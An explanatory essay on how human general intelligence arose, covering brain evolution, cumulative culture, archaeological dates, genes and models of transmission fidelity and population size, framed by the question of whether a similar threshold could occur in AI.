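# What made human general intelligence possible, and what it implies for AI thresholds

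## What is the leap that needs explaining?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including ones that evolution never selected for. Humans have it to an unusual degree. They can do algebra and land spacecraft, for example, though neither ability helped their ancestors leave more children. Chimpanzees, which along with bonobos are humans' closest living relatives, make tools, prepare for the near future and learn from one another, but they have no science or industry. The human and chimpanzee lines split roughly seven million years ago, and the two species' brains are still alike in most respects. Psychologists and anthropologists have long asked what changed among the hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since that split). AI researchers have recently taken up the question too, because a modest change that had enormous consequences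 in human ancestors might have a counterpart in machines.

### Two similar brains

The obvious difference is brain size. Bradbury (2005), in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, reports that human brains weigh about 1,300 grams on average and great ape brains only 300 to 500 grams, in bodies of similar size, which makes the human brain 2.6 to 4.3 times as heavy. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021), a review of research comparing humans with other animals, puts it at three times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say "three or four times larger" in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* (2025), an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They add that humans and chimpanzees both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and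 that humans have no extra "engineering" module that would account for the moon landings.

This is roughly right, though the human brain is not an evenly enlarged chimpanzee brain. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025) compares each region's share of total brain volume in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. Parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes take up a larger share in humans than in the other two species, while the shares of the sensorimotor cortex and the white matter are the same in all three. The human brain also differs in shape, independently of size. Brain scans of 91 humans and 78 chimpanzees in *Cerebral torque is human specific and unrelated to brain size* (2019) show a slight twist in the human brain, with the right side more prominent at the front and the left at the back.

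Researchers disagree about how much such details matter. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, the psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) think the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, has mostly just grown in humans, though many researchers once thought it was qualitatively special. They see its growth as continuing a trend, begun in an ancestor shared with other apes, in which the parts of the brain scale together. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that measures of size show no link to behaviour, whereas the large-scale connections between areas help predict what a part of the brain is for. Laland and Seed list many known differences, including more connections within the prefrontal cortex, longer development and more neurons, and say only that any of them might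 improve cognition.

In gross anatomy, the human brain has the same parts but about three times as much of them, and whether the wiring differs is an open question. *The prefrontal cortex* (2023) reviews five decades of work on goal-directed behaviour and describes a continuum in prefrontal functions from other primates to humans, but strikingly different abilities and achievements. The brain differs in size by a factor of three or four, but nobody has a scale for measuring the difference in what it achieves.

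### Three things called "the leap"

Intelligence tests may not provide a scale for measuring the leap. In humans, scores on different mental tasks rise and fall together, and a single statistical factor, *g*, accounts for more than 40% of the variation. Researchers have found something similar within species of mice and rats, and a related pattern (capital *G*) across primate species. But Cantlon and Piantadosi warn that variation within a species may not have the same causes as variation between species. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) attributes much of the confusion in this field to definitions, some of which refer to results on tasks and others to the processes behind them.

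According to Laland and Seed, comparative experiments have so far produced little evidence that humans are vastly better than other animals at domain-general thinking. They add that there have been few direct comparisons, and that human brains differ enough from those of other animals for such a superiority to remain plausible. This lack of evidence seems at odds with what humans have achieved, partly because "the leap" can refer to what one person can do unaided, what a group knows after generations of accumulation, or what a species can do to its environment, and experiments on individuals directly test only individual ability.

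In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large battery of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world, but the children were ahead of both apes in dealing with the social world. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence. Testing children this young keeps literacy and schooling out of the comparison, but we can learn fairly little about adults from the results. Children left to make a tool on their own, for instance by bending a wire into a hook, do not seem to beat other flexible tool users until they are eight or nine, according to Laland and Seed, and by then other people have been teaching them for years. Adults are even harder to test "unaided" because they already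 know counting systems and fractions, which are inherited tools for thinking, as Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) point out in *What Makes Us Smart?*

Accumulated knowledge is easier to isolate, because history contains several cases of people who had to survive without the local knowledge they needed. Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition set out in 1845 with a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead poisoning from the tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a millennium. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) uses the case to argue that intelligence alone does not keep people alive in the Arctic. The sailors had the same brains as the Netsilik and two years to work out how to survive, but they still died. When Roald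 Amundsen wintered on the island in 1903 and 1904, he asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and his crew survived.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide a cleaner natural experiment than the sailors, who were sick and possibly poisoned. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the group's older and more knowledgeable members, and the group lost the skill of making kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them. They went without for some forty years, until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools in about 1862, and the Polar Inuit took them up at once. Boyd and colleagues report that the population declined during the gap and grew after it. People's innate ability presumably changed little in the 1820s or in 1862, but their stock of cumulative culture changed both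 times. Cumulative culture means knowledge and techniques that people improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

Most people who contrast humans with chimpanzees have in mind humans' power over the environment. Laland and Seed mention that humans have a population size and range out of line with those of other vertebrates, and control vast flows of energy and matter. Much of this power came late. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) reports that the signs used by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe had about the same information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing. This capacity is an upper limit on what the signs could have encoded, and people may not have used all of it. But the comparison suggests that people were mentally capable of simple record-keeping some thirty thousand years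 before the first cities.

The causes can therefore differ. A mutation that improved memory would raise individual ability. A larger or better-connected population can hold more know-how with no change in anyone's brain, and Henrich and Muthukrishna even say that the same person will appear more creative in a larger network. A participant in the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that power over the environment may also depend on climate, available materials and luck. Another participant complains that debates about "human-level" AI fail to distinguish between a modern educated person, humanity as a whole and a randomly chosen *Homo sapiens* from history. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to debates about chimpanzees.

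The three can still depend on one another. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) concludes that social learning takes hold reliably only when individuals are in a middle range of ability. Less able individuals behave too poorly to be worth copying, and more able ones hardly need to copy. If that carries over from the model populations to real animals, which the paper leaves for future work to test, a small rise in individual ability could have made accumulation possible.

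### How a small change can have a large effect

A huge difference in outcome does not require a huge difference in cause. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with nuclear fission. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split and release more neutrons. Some of these escape, and some go on to split other nuclei. What decides the fate of the reaction is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to, called the multiplication factor. If this factor is *k* and the reaction begins with *N*₀ neutrons, then after *n* generations the number is

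*N* = *N*₀ × *k*ⁿ

Suppose that *k* is 0.99 in one reaction and 1.01 in another. After ten generations they are still close, with the first at 0.90 of its starting level and the second at 1.10. After a hundred generations, they are at 0.37 and 2.7. After a thousand, the first has shrunk to about 0.00004 of its starting level and the second has grown to about 21,000 times its starting level. A 2% difference in *k* has produced a nearly 500-million-fold difference in the result.

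The physics is the same when *k* is 0.99 as when it is 1.01, and adding uranium a little at a time moves *k* smoothly past one. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in an underlying quantity produces a large change in outcome as the quantity passes a critical value. So a gradual increase in hominin brain size does not rule out an abrupt change in what hominins could do.

In the fission case, a 2% difference has a large effect because it compounds over many repetitions. Anyone who proposes a similar threshold in human evolution ought to be able to say what was compounding. An obvious candidate is know-how passed from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe another route to a threshold, in which several components must each be good enough before the whole works, so the last improvement seems responsible for the entire effect.

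Yudkowsky and Soares say that the contrast between humans and chimpanzees "looks like evidence" that humans crossed at least one threshold. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, whose author disclaims any expertise, gives a reason to agree. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they do not dominate leopards or remake the landscape, and leopards sometimes kill them. If power simply rose with intelligence, we would expect to see smaller versions of human dominance throughout the animal kingdom. But chimpanzees and modern humans are only two points, and every hominin in between is extinct. A gradual change could have left the same gap between the survivors as a sudden one, so we need fossils and artefacts to tell how sudden the change was. What it would imply for AI is a separate question.

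### The candidates

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what made the difference. They offer four possibilities, without much argument for any of them.

The communication hypothesis holds that the decisive change was the ability to pass knowledge between individuals accurately and in quantity. Its most direct use is to explain how knowledge accumulates, because the more reliably people copy a technique, the more there is for the next generation to improve. The abstraction hypothesis holds that the decisive change was the ability to form and combine concepts not tied to particular perceptions. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, abstract concepts are what made communication so valuable. A creature that can refer only to what is in front of it has little to pass on, so the two hypotheses compete less than they first appear to.

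The multi-factor hypothesis is that several abilities each had to be good enough before their combination produced general intelligence. Laland and Seed come close to this view based on experimental evidence. They find no trait that is unique to humans and sufficient on its own to explain human performance. They find many areas in which humans are unusually capable, and they think these capabilities reinforce one another. The remaining possibility is that the key change was something nobody has yet recognised. This can't be tested because it makes no predictions, but it is reasonable to keep in mind while all the named candidates fit the evidence imperfectly.

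Cantlon and Piantadosi propose a candidate missing from the list, the capacity hypothesis. It holds that the other differences came from a general increase in how much information a brain can store and pass between subsystems, such as memory, attention and learning, per unit of time. Much of their case is against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which trace human thought to a single specialised adaptation such as grammar or insight into other minds. They argue that language, mathematics and toolmaking call for very different mental representations, and that an adaptation for grammar is unlikely to explain arithmetic. Children also have to learn nearly all of these skills, so they don't inherit them ready-made. Each silver bullet is proposed as the unique key, and they can't all be. Combining them avoids that contradiction but requires a new adaptation for every new behaviour, which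 explains very little.

Their criticism is stronger against a narrow theory of grammar than against the communication hypothesis in general, which is compatible with better memory and faster learning having made accurate copying possible. Greater capacity might have been the cause, changing the world through communication.

### What changed, and why it paid

All these candidates concern what changed in cognition. Why natural selection favoured the change is a separate question, though the literature often conflates the two. Brains use a great deal of energy, so larger ones had to bring enough benefit to make up for it. One proposal involves cooking. A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of a loop in which food processing allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, which supported more culture, which favoured bigger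 brains again. Another proposal is that individuals in larger groups had more relationships to manage, and those who managed them well may have had more surviving offspring. A third concerns infant care. *Consciousness* (2014) points out that crows and apes, both good problem solvers, have young that stay vulnerable for a long time and parents that invest heavily in them. It proposes that the care mechanism itself helped animals to acquire objective knowledge.

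Such proposals can be true without explaining what the bigger brain did differently. Cooked food would have supplied the energy for extra neurons whether those neurons improved memory, speech or abstract thought, so accepting the cooking explanation doesn't settle which of the candidates was decisive.

Culture is harder to place because it appears as both a cause and a result of the change. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022) argues that the foraging way of life, with its high mobility, extended kinship and wide social networks, created the selective pressure for accurate transmission and teaching. Laland and Seed argue that social learning and cooperative foraging gave hominins access to the rich, hard-to-get foods that a very large brain needs, and that longer lives gave them more time to profit from skills that took years to master. On this account, better learning was part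 of what changed, and the food it brought in was part of why selection favoured still more of it.

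## How suddenly did human abilities appear?

Hominins left bones, stone tools and, much later, ornaments and pictures, most of which archaeologists can date at least roughly. The table below gives the earliest reasonably secure trace of several milestones. Most of the older dates come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), a review centred on Africa. Most of the later ones come from *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025), which lists 103 Palaeolithic (Old Stone Age) skills and customs and when each became established.

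| Years ago | Earliest trace |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Flaked stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya |
| 2.9 million | Oldowan tools: sharp flakes struck from a stone held in the hand |
| 1.75 million | Acheulean tools, including hand-axes worked on both faces |
| 780,000 (possibly 1.5 million) | Use of fire |
| 500,000 | Tools fixed to handles; selected pigments |
| 400,000 | Wooden structures and spears; stone cores shaped in advance to yield a planned flake |
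| 140,000 | Ornaments made from natural objects |
| 110,000 | Engraved abstract marks |
| 45,000 | Paintings of recognisable things |
| 11,000 | Farming |
| 6,000 to 5,000 | Number symbols, then writing |

Some of these dates could easily change. For example, Key dates the first barbed bone points to 800,000 years ago, while Colagè and d'Errico date them to 95,000 years ago. This is probably because Colagè and d'Errico date the first consolidated appearance of a skill, which can leave out an isolated early find.

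Most of the growth in brain size happened before anyone made an ornament. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) lists a brain volume of 446 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus afarensis*, which walked upright in Africa more than three million years ago. The figure is 624 for *Homo habilis*, 991 for *Homo erectus*, 1,242 for *Homo heidelbergensis* and 1,349 for modern humans. So *Homo heidelbergensis*, which came before our species, had 92% of the modern volume. Neanderthals had slightly more than we do, at 1,404.

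Brain growth was uneven. Key reports that brains grew within species as well as from one species to the next, at rates that varied by species. One exception was *Homo floresiensis*, a late species from Indonesia with a brain of only 426 cubic centimetres. In our own species, brains seem to have shrunk over the last 30,000 years, according to research that Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues cite. Farming and writing arrived in that period, so bigger brains can't have been their immediate cause.

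### Was there a revolution 50,000 years ago?

Many archaeologists once thought that modern behaviour arrived abruptly, about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Richard Klein, the best-known defender of this view, suspected that a genetic change was responsible, perhaps one that made complex language possible. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes the claim that only remains younger than 40,000 years routinely imply the ingenuity and social organisation of historic hunter-gatherers. It also quotes a strict standard for claims of earlier art, which requires fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers. This standard sensibly guards against accidental scratches and misdated finds, but it would also exclude genuine early art if people made little of it or made it from materials that rot.

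McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued against this account. People with modern skeletons were living in Africa and the Levant more than 100,000 years ago, so the revolution model implies that they were behaviourally primitive for tens of thousands of years. McBrearty and Brooks attributed this impression to Eurocentric bias and neglect of the African evidence. They found many of the supposedly revolutionary behaviours in the African Middle Stone Age, tens of thousands of years earlier than the model allows. These included blades, bone tools, specialised hunting, fishing, long-distance trade, pigments and decoration. The evidence was scattered across sites far apart in space and time, which suggested to them that people in Africa had assembled modern behaviour gradually and later carried it elsewhere. They traced the start of this process to between 250,000 and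 300,000 years ago.

The charge of Eurocentrism fits the MIT handout's version less well, because that version also has modern behaviour appearing first in Africa. The two sides disagree over timing and whether scattered early examples count. The archaeologist John Shea, who makes stone tools himself, came to doubt the revolution while digging at a 195,000-year-old site in Ethiopia. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't*, the tools there showed skilled handling of several kinds of rock and did not look very different from what a toolmaker could produce today.

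By our count, 21 of the 103 skills and customs on Colagè and d'Errico's list first appear between 50,000 and 35,000 years ago. Another 19, including bows, bone awls, perforated beads and fish traps, first appear between 80,000 and 65,000 years ago. These counts fit a series of accelerations better than a single sudden change. They are rough, though, because they depend on how finely the list divides things up. For example, eight of the 21 later entries are types of picture or carving.

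The later surge in symbolic objects, after 45,000 years ago, does seem to be real. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel that tested whether the number rises only because older objects are more likely to have decayed, and rejected that explanation. But the fact that people made many more of these objects doesn't tell us whether they had gained a new ability to make them.

### When did know-how begin to accumulate?

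Beads and paintings are indirect evidence of ability. Another approach is to date the start of cumulative culture. Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to do this using stone tools, which survive from every period, in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*.

Paige and Perreault counted the distinct steps, or "procedural units", in each method of toolmaking. They had drawn up a list of 33 units and used published descriptions of the artefacts to record which ones were present in each method. The comparison covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert. They also estimated how many steps a toolmaker could manage without inherited know-how, using the stone tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which people with no experience tried to make stone tools, and random flaking.

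*ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024), a university press release, reports how many steps toolmaking took in three periods. From 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, it stayed within the baseline range of 1 to 6 steps. From 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago, it took 4 to 7 steps, at most one step above the baseline maximum. After that, it took 5 to 18. Scientific American contrasts a flake from Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, which took three steps, with a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, which took 19, one more than the press release's maximum. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins depended on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

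The "at least" matters because the baseline may be too high. Some of the inexperienced toolmakers were modern humans, who can presumably invent more unaided than *Homo habilis* could. A modern beginner might be able to invent a five-step tool that a lone *habilis* could not, in which case *habilis* must have learned to make it from others. Stone tools also provide no evidence about skills in working wood or hide or preparing food. And the third period spans 600,000 years, so its range of 5 to 18 steps can't show how much of the increase came near the start.

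Another measure suggests that toolmaking became more complex earlier. Researchers at Emory University (2021) recorded the actions involved in making flakes and hand-axes, then compressed the recurring patterns into rules, like those of a grammar. By this and other measures, making a hand-axe was about twice as complex as making a simple flake. Hand-axes first appeared more than a million years before Paige and Perreault's turning point. The two results are compatible, because a method can become twice as complex and still be simple enough for one person to reinvent.

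Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools, and found none. If Paige and Perreault are also right, hominins before 600,000 years ago kept a craft going for more than a million years without adding much to it. They could presumably learn from one another well enough to preserve a skill but not well enough to build on it, unless they had no need for better tools.

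### The sapient paradox

Farming, writing and science all came long after 600,000 years ago. In 1996 the archaeologist Colin Renfrew pointed out the long delay between the appearance of anatomically modern humans and the behaviour that now seems most distinctive of them, which became known as the sapient paradox. If our species is about 300,000 years old, it went without farming for the first 96% of its existence and without writing for about 98%, even though for most of that time people had roughly the brains we have now.

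Biology probably doesn't explain the delay. After the last ice age, people began farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within several thousand years of one another. Some of these populations had been separated for well over ten thousand years, so a new mutation could not have reached them all in time. A warmer and steadier climate is a more plausible trigger. Population size may also have mattered, since small, scattered groups could have kept losing what they invented.

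The paradox arises only if we expect achievements to follow promptly from ability. A child born 100,000 years ago but raised today might well learn calculus, though nobody can test this. The child's parents lacked the things calculus depends on, including numerals, writing and enough spare food to support people who did mathematics. Each took a long time to develop and made the next easier, which would explain why the milestones in the table come closer together without further change in the brain.

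### Did general ability grow in bursts?

The archaeological evidence covers only toolmaking hominins. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues tried to reconstruct the general ability of extinct primates more broadly, including hominins. They started with living species' scores on capital *G*, the factor behind differences in ability between species. The scores came from a survey of more than 4,000 publications and reflected how often researchers had reported each species using tools, innovating, learning from others, deceiving others or extracting hidden food, corrected for how much the species had been studied. Across 68 living primate species, those with larger brains tended to score higher. The team used this relationship to estimate *G* for 68 extinct species from their skull volume. They then placed the scores on a family tree and compared eight models of how *G* might have evolved.

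The model that fitted best, by a wide margin, was one in which *G* changes when species split and hardly at all between splits. Biologists call this pattern punctuated. The largest increase, which the paper's title calls an "explosion", came after the gorilla line separated about ten million years ago from the line leading to chimpanzees and humans.

The *G* scores for extinct species are calculated from brain volume with a formula, so a burst in *G* among them is a burst in brain size, not direct evidence of a leap in intelligence. The human score is also estimated from brain size, even though we can test human abilities directly. The formula is based on living primates with brains of up to about 490 cubic centimetres, and modern human brains are nearly three times that size.

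Even within the normal range, brain size can be a poor guide. Gorillas have 490-cubic-centimetre brains, but their *G* score is about average for a primate. Chimpanzees have smaller brains, at 368 cubic centimetres, yet score more than a standard deviation above average. Neanderthals' estimated ability is slightly higher than that of modern humans, which may be correct but follows automatically from their larger skulls. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found that their scores agreed closely with an older measure of mental flexibility, but they acknowledge that the older measure also estimates ability from skull size.

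So the study is better evidence about the pace of brain growth than about thought. An "explosion" lasting ten million years could also have consisted of many small steps, and it began long before any distinctively human trait appeared.

### What can genes tell us?

A single recent mutation would be the simplest explanation for a sudden change, and some linguists still think such a mutation produced syntax. For several years the gene FOXP2 seemed a promising candidate. Geneticists identified it through a British family in which about half the members, over three generations, had severe difficulty speaking and carried a damaged copy of the gene. *Molecular evolution of FOXP2, a gene involved in speech and language* (Enard et al., 2002) reported that the human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two of its roughly 700 amino acids. The paper also reported signs of a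 selective sweep, in which a useful variant spreads so quickly that the DNA around it spreads too, leaving little variation nearby. It dated the sweep to the last 200,000 years, which fitted the idea that better speech had triggered modern behaviour.

Later studies undermined this account. In 2007 geneticists found both changes in Neanderthal DNA, which suggests that they are older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans. In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson and colleagues (2018) repeated the search for a sweep using hundreds of genomes from around the world and found no sign of recent selection for the human version. The original study had used only 20 people, and the apparent signal seems to have come from the mixture of ancestries among them. FOXP2 clearly matters for speech, since damage to it causes a speech disorder,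 but it need not be what changed when speech appeared.

More recently, researchers have studied genes and variants found only in the human line. The gene ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago, when part of an older gene was copied. When Heide and colleagues (2020) introduced it into marmoset fetuses, the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, grew larger and began to fold, though it is normally almost smooth in marmosets. Neanderthals had this gene too, so it may help explain why hominin brains grew, but not changes unique to our species. Tajima and colleagues (2025) studied a variant of another gene, NOVA1, that nearly all living people have and Neanderthals lacked. Mice given the human variant produced different calls.

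Experiments like these can establish that a genetic change affects a brain, and ancient DNA can help to date the change. Showing that it contributed to general intelligence is much harder, and a change in a mouse's squeaks is not clearly a step toward language. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 10,000 genes, around half of those that code for proteins, influence cognitive ability in living people. The differences between species could have fewer causes than the differences between people, but the estimate gives little reason to look for a single decisive gene.

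### What the dates rule out

A single change 50,000 years ago would have come too late to explain hand-axes, tools with handles or the first ornaments, and too early to explain farming without a further cause. Any other date has the same problem, because the milestones are too spread out for one recent change to explain them all.

The dates are much weaker evidence about when an ability began, because an ability must be at least as old as its first trace but may be far older. Key uses the spacing of known sites to estimate statistically that hominins first flaked stone deliberately about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest known tools. The delay could be longer for symbolic thought. Colagè and d'Errico cite work by Stibbard-Hawkes on present-day African foragers, whose minds are as modern as anyone's but who may leave very few lasting symbolic objects because they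 move often and use perishable materials. An archaeologist who dug up their camps in 50,000 years might wrongly conclude that they had no symbols.

This also means a slow start doesn't rule out a threshold. In the fission example, the reaction just past the critical point had grown by only 10% after ten generations. If know-how began to compound around 600,000 years ago, the next hundred thousand years might have looked much like the previous hundred thousand.

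## Did better communication make the difference?

The communication hypothesis would explain how a species with moderately better brains developed vastly better technology. No individual has to be clever enough to invent a kayak, let alone a spacecraft, as long as people copy one another accurately and occasionally improve on what they copy.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this process to a ratchet, which turns one way and doesn't slip back. Many animals invent new tricks, but a trick dies with its inventor unless others copy it. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) summarises Tomasello's argument that only humans have a working ratchet, because accurate imitation, teaching and language preserve each improvement until someone adds the next. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) reviews *The Secret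 of Our Success* by Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist behind the cooking argument mentioned earlier. According to the review, Henrich credits the products of cumulative culture, rather than individual cleverness, with letting humans live almost anywhere and dominate most other animals.

The arrows of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, show how much a person can inherit this way. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes a 14-step procedure for making them, which used seven tools, four of them specific to arrow-making, along with four kinds of wood and six other materials. A small mistake in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could ruin the arrow. It is hard to imagine one person working all this out, but a young hunter could learn it from a good teacher.

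The hunter doesn't need to know why each step works. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory research on culture, reports that solutions can improve over successive generations of participants who don't correctly understand why they work. People only need to copy the successful solutions and drop the rest. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* mentions one such experiment, in which people made a wheel turn faster over several generations without learning the physics behind it.

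### Why a little more accuracy matters

Transmission fidelity is the probability that a learner copies a skill or idea correctly. Suppose that one person teaches a skill to another, who teaches it to a third, and so on, and that each copy succeeds with probability *p*. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first succeeded, which has probability *p*, and the third only if both earlier ones succeeded, which has probability *p*². The average length of the chain, counting the failed link at the end, is therefore

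1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.90, the chain lasts 10 links on average. Halving the failure rate doubles the length, so the chain lasts 20 links when *p* is 0.95, and it lasts 100 when *p* is 0.99. A skill has a 12% chance of surviving 20 copies in a row when *p* is 0.90 and a 36% chance when *p* is 0.95. The longer a skill survives, the more likely someone is to improve it.

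The chain gets longer at an increasing rate as *p* rises, but its behaviour does not change at any critical value. A critical value appears once each person has several learners. If everyone who knows a skill has *m* learners, an average of *m* × *p* of them pick it up, and this number works like the multiplication factor in a nuclear reaction. With two learners each, a skill that people copy correctly 45% of the time will die out, while one that they copy correctly 55% of the time can spread through the group. However, skills differ in difficulty, so they would not all reach the critical value at the same time. A species whose copying slowly improved might keep simple skills first and harder ones later, so its total know-how could grow quite smoothly.

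Lewis and Laland used a computer simulation to test whether longer-lasting skills lead to cumulative culture. The simulation tracks the cultural traits of a whole group and doesn't model individuals copying one another. It uses the rate at which the group loses traits as a stand-in for copying fidelity, since earlier work had found that traits last much longer when people copy them more accurately. Each group starts with two of ten possible basic traits and goes through 5,000 events. At each event the group invents another basic trait, combines two traits it has, modifies a trait or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear.

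Culture accumulated only when losses made up half of all events or fewer. At exactly half it accumulated a little, and the number, complexity and usefulness of traits rose sharply when the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. By itself, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how cumulative a group's culture was. The rate of combining traits explained 30%, and the rate of inventing new basic traits had no significant effect.

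This threshold is partly a matter of arithmetic, because one of the four events has to happen at every step. When the loss rate is above 0.5, a group loses traits more often than it gains them, and nothing can accumulate for long. Lewis and Laland recognised the related problem that a lower loss rate in this set-up automatically means more creativity, so they ran a second set of simulations in which the four rates varied independently. Loss still mattered most. That supports their claim about the importance of fidelity, but the value of 0.5 has no particular meaning for real animals. As they acknowledged, nobody had measured how faithfully different species copy, or how much more faithful teaching is than watching.

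The simulation also undermines the idea that progress depends on exceptional inventors. At the same loss rate of 0.4, the cultures of groups that mostly invented new basic traits soon stopped growing, while those of groups that mostly combined and modified existing traits grew exponentially. Accurate copying also had a drawback, because groups that modified traits often and rarely lost any accumulated inferior versions alongside the good ones.

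### How many people does it take?

Henrich's 2004 model asks a different question: how many people must learn from one another for a skill to improve? Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, usually does worse, and occasionally does better through luck or experiment. The average skill then changes from one generation to the next by

Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *z̄* is the group's average skill and Δ*z̄* is the change in it. *N* is the number of learners who share information, and ln is the natural logarithm. *α* is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the expert's skill, so it is large for skills that are hard to copy. *β* is how widely the results vary. The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the lopsided bell curve Henrich assumed for those results.

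We can build the equation in two steps. In a group of *N* people whose skills follow this curve, the best person is ahead of the average by *β* × ln *N*, since a larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional. Learners who copy that person typically fall short of them by *α*, but the few who do unusually well raise the learners' average by 0.577*β*. Average skill rises from one generation to the next if the expert's lead is larger than this net loss from copying, and falls if it is smaller, even though everyone is learning from the best person available.

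The break-even point is where Δ*z̄* equals zero, which gives a critical population of

*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

For a skill with *α*/*β* = 7, the critical population is e to the power 6.423, or about 616 learners. With *β* set to 1, a group of 800 would improve by 0.26 units per generation, while a group of 400 would lose 0.43. The critical population rises to about 1,670 for a slightly harder skill, with *α*/*β* = 8, and falls to about 230 for a slightly easier one, with *α*/*β* = 6.

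So a change of one in *α*/*β* has the same effect as multiplying or dividing the population by 2.7. A group that found a better way to teach could maintain a skill with far fewer people, so the model supports the communication hypothesis as well as a theory about population. Surprisingly, it also implies that varied mistakes are useful. Nobody outdoes the expert if everyone makes the same error, but when errors vary widely, a few will be improvements that everyone can copy next time.

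Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. People on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of these, along with hundreds of more specialised tools, such as boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. Tasmanians had stopped making some things that their ancestors made. At one site, Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 3,000 years later, and then bone tools disappeared. Stone tools got slightly better over the same period. The model predicts this pattern when a population shrinks below the critical size for hard skills but stays above the critical size for easy ones.

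Henrich estimated that about 800 of the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians were learning any given skill. He rejected the idea that the cold coast made the missing tools unnecessary. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder but otherwise similar place, and they had bows, nets, barbed spears and canoes with paddles. They also had at least twice Tasmania's population and were in contact with larger groups to the north. But the Tasmanian evidence is open to dispute. For example, Henrich mentions an argument that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished, rather than forgotten how.

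### The dispute over population

Krist Vaesen and three colleagues criticized the model in 2016, partly because it assumes that everyone can find and copy the best practitioner. When they simulated populations in which people learned only from their parents or followed the majority, the link between population size and complexity disappeared. They also disputed the archaeological evidence. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they concluded that no data show modern behaviour emerging during a period of population growth, and that even the Tasmanian record does not fit the model.

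Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If only a fraction *s* of learners seek out the expert and the rest copy their parents, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *s*. Skills then improve or decline more slowly, but the critical population is the same for any *s* above zero. They also argued that people in small-scale societies do learn from people other than their parents. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

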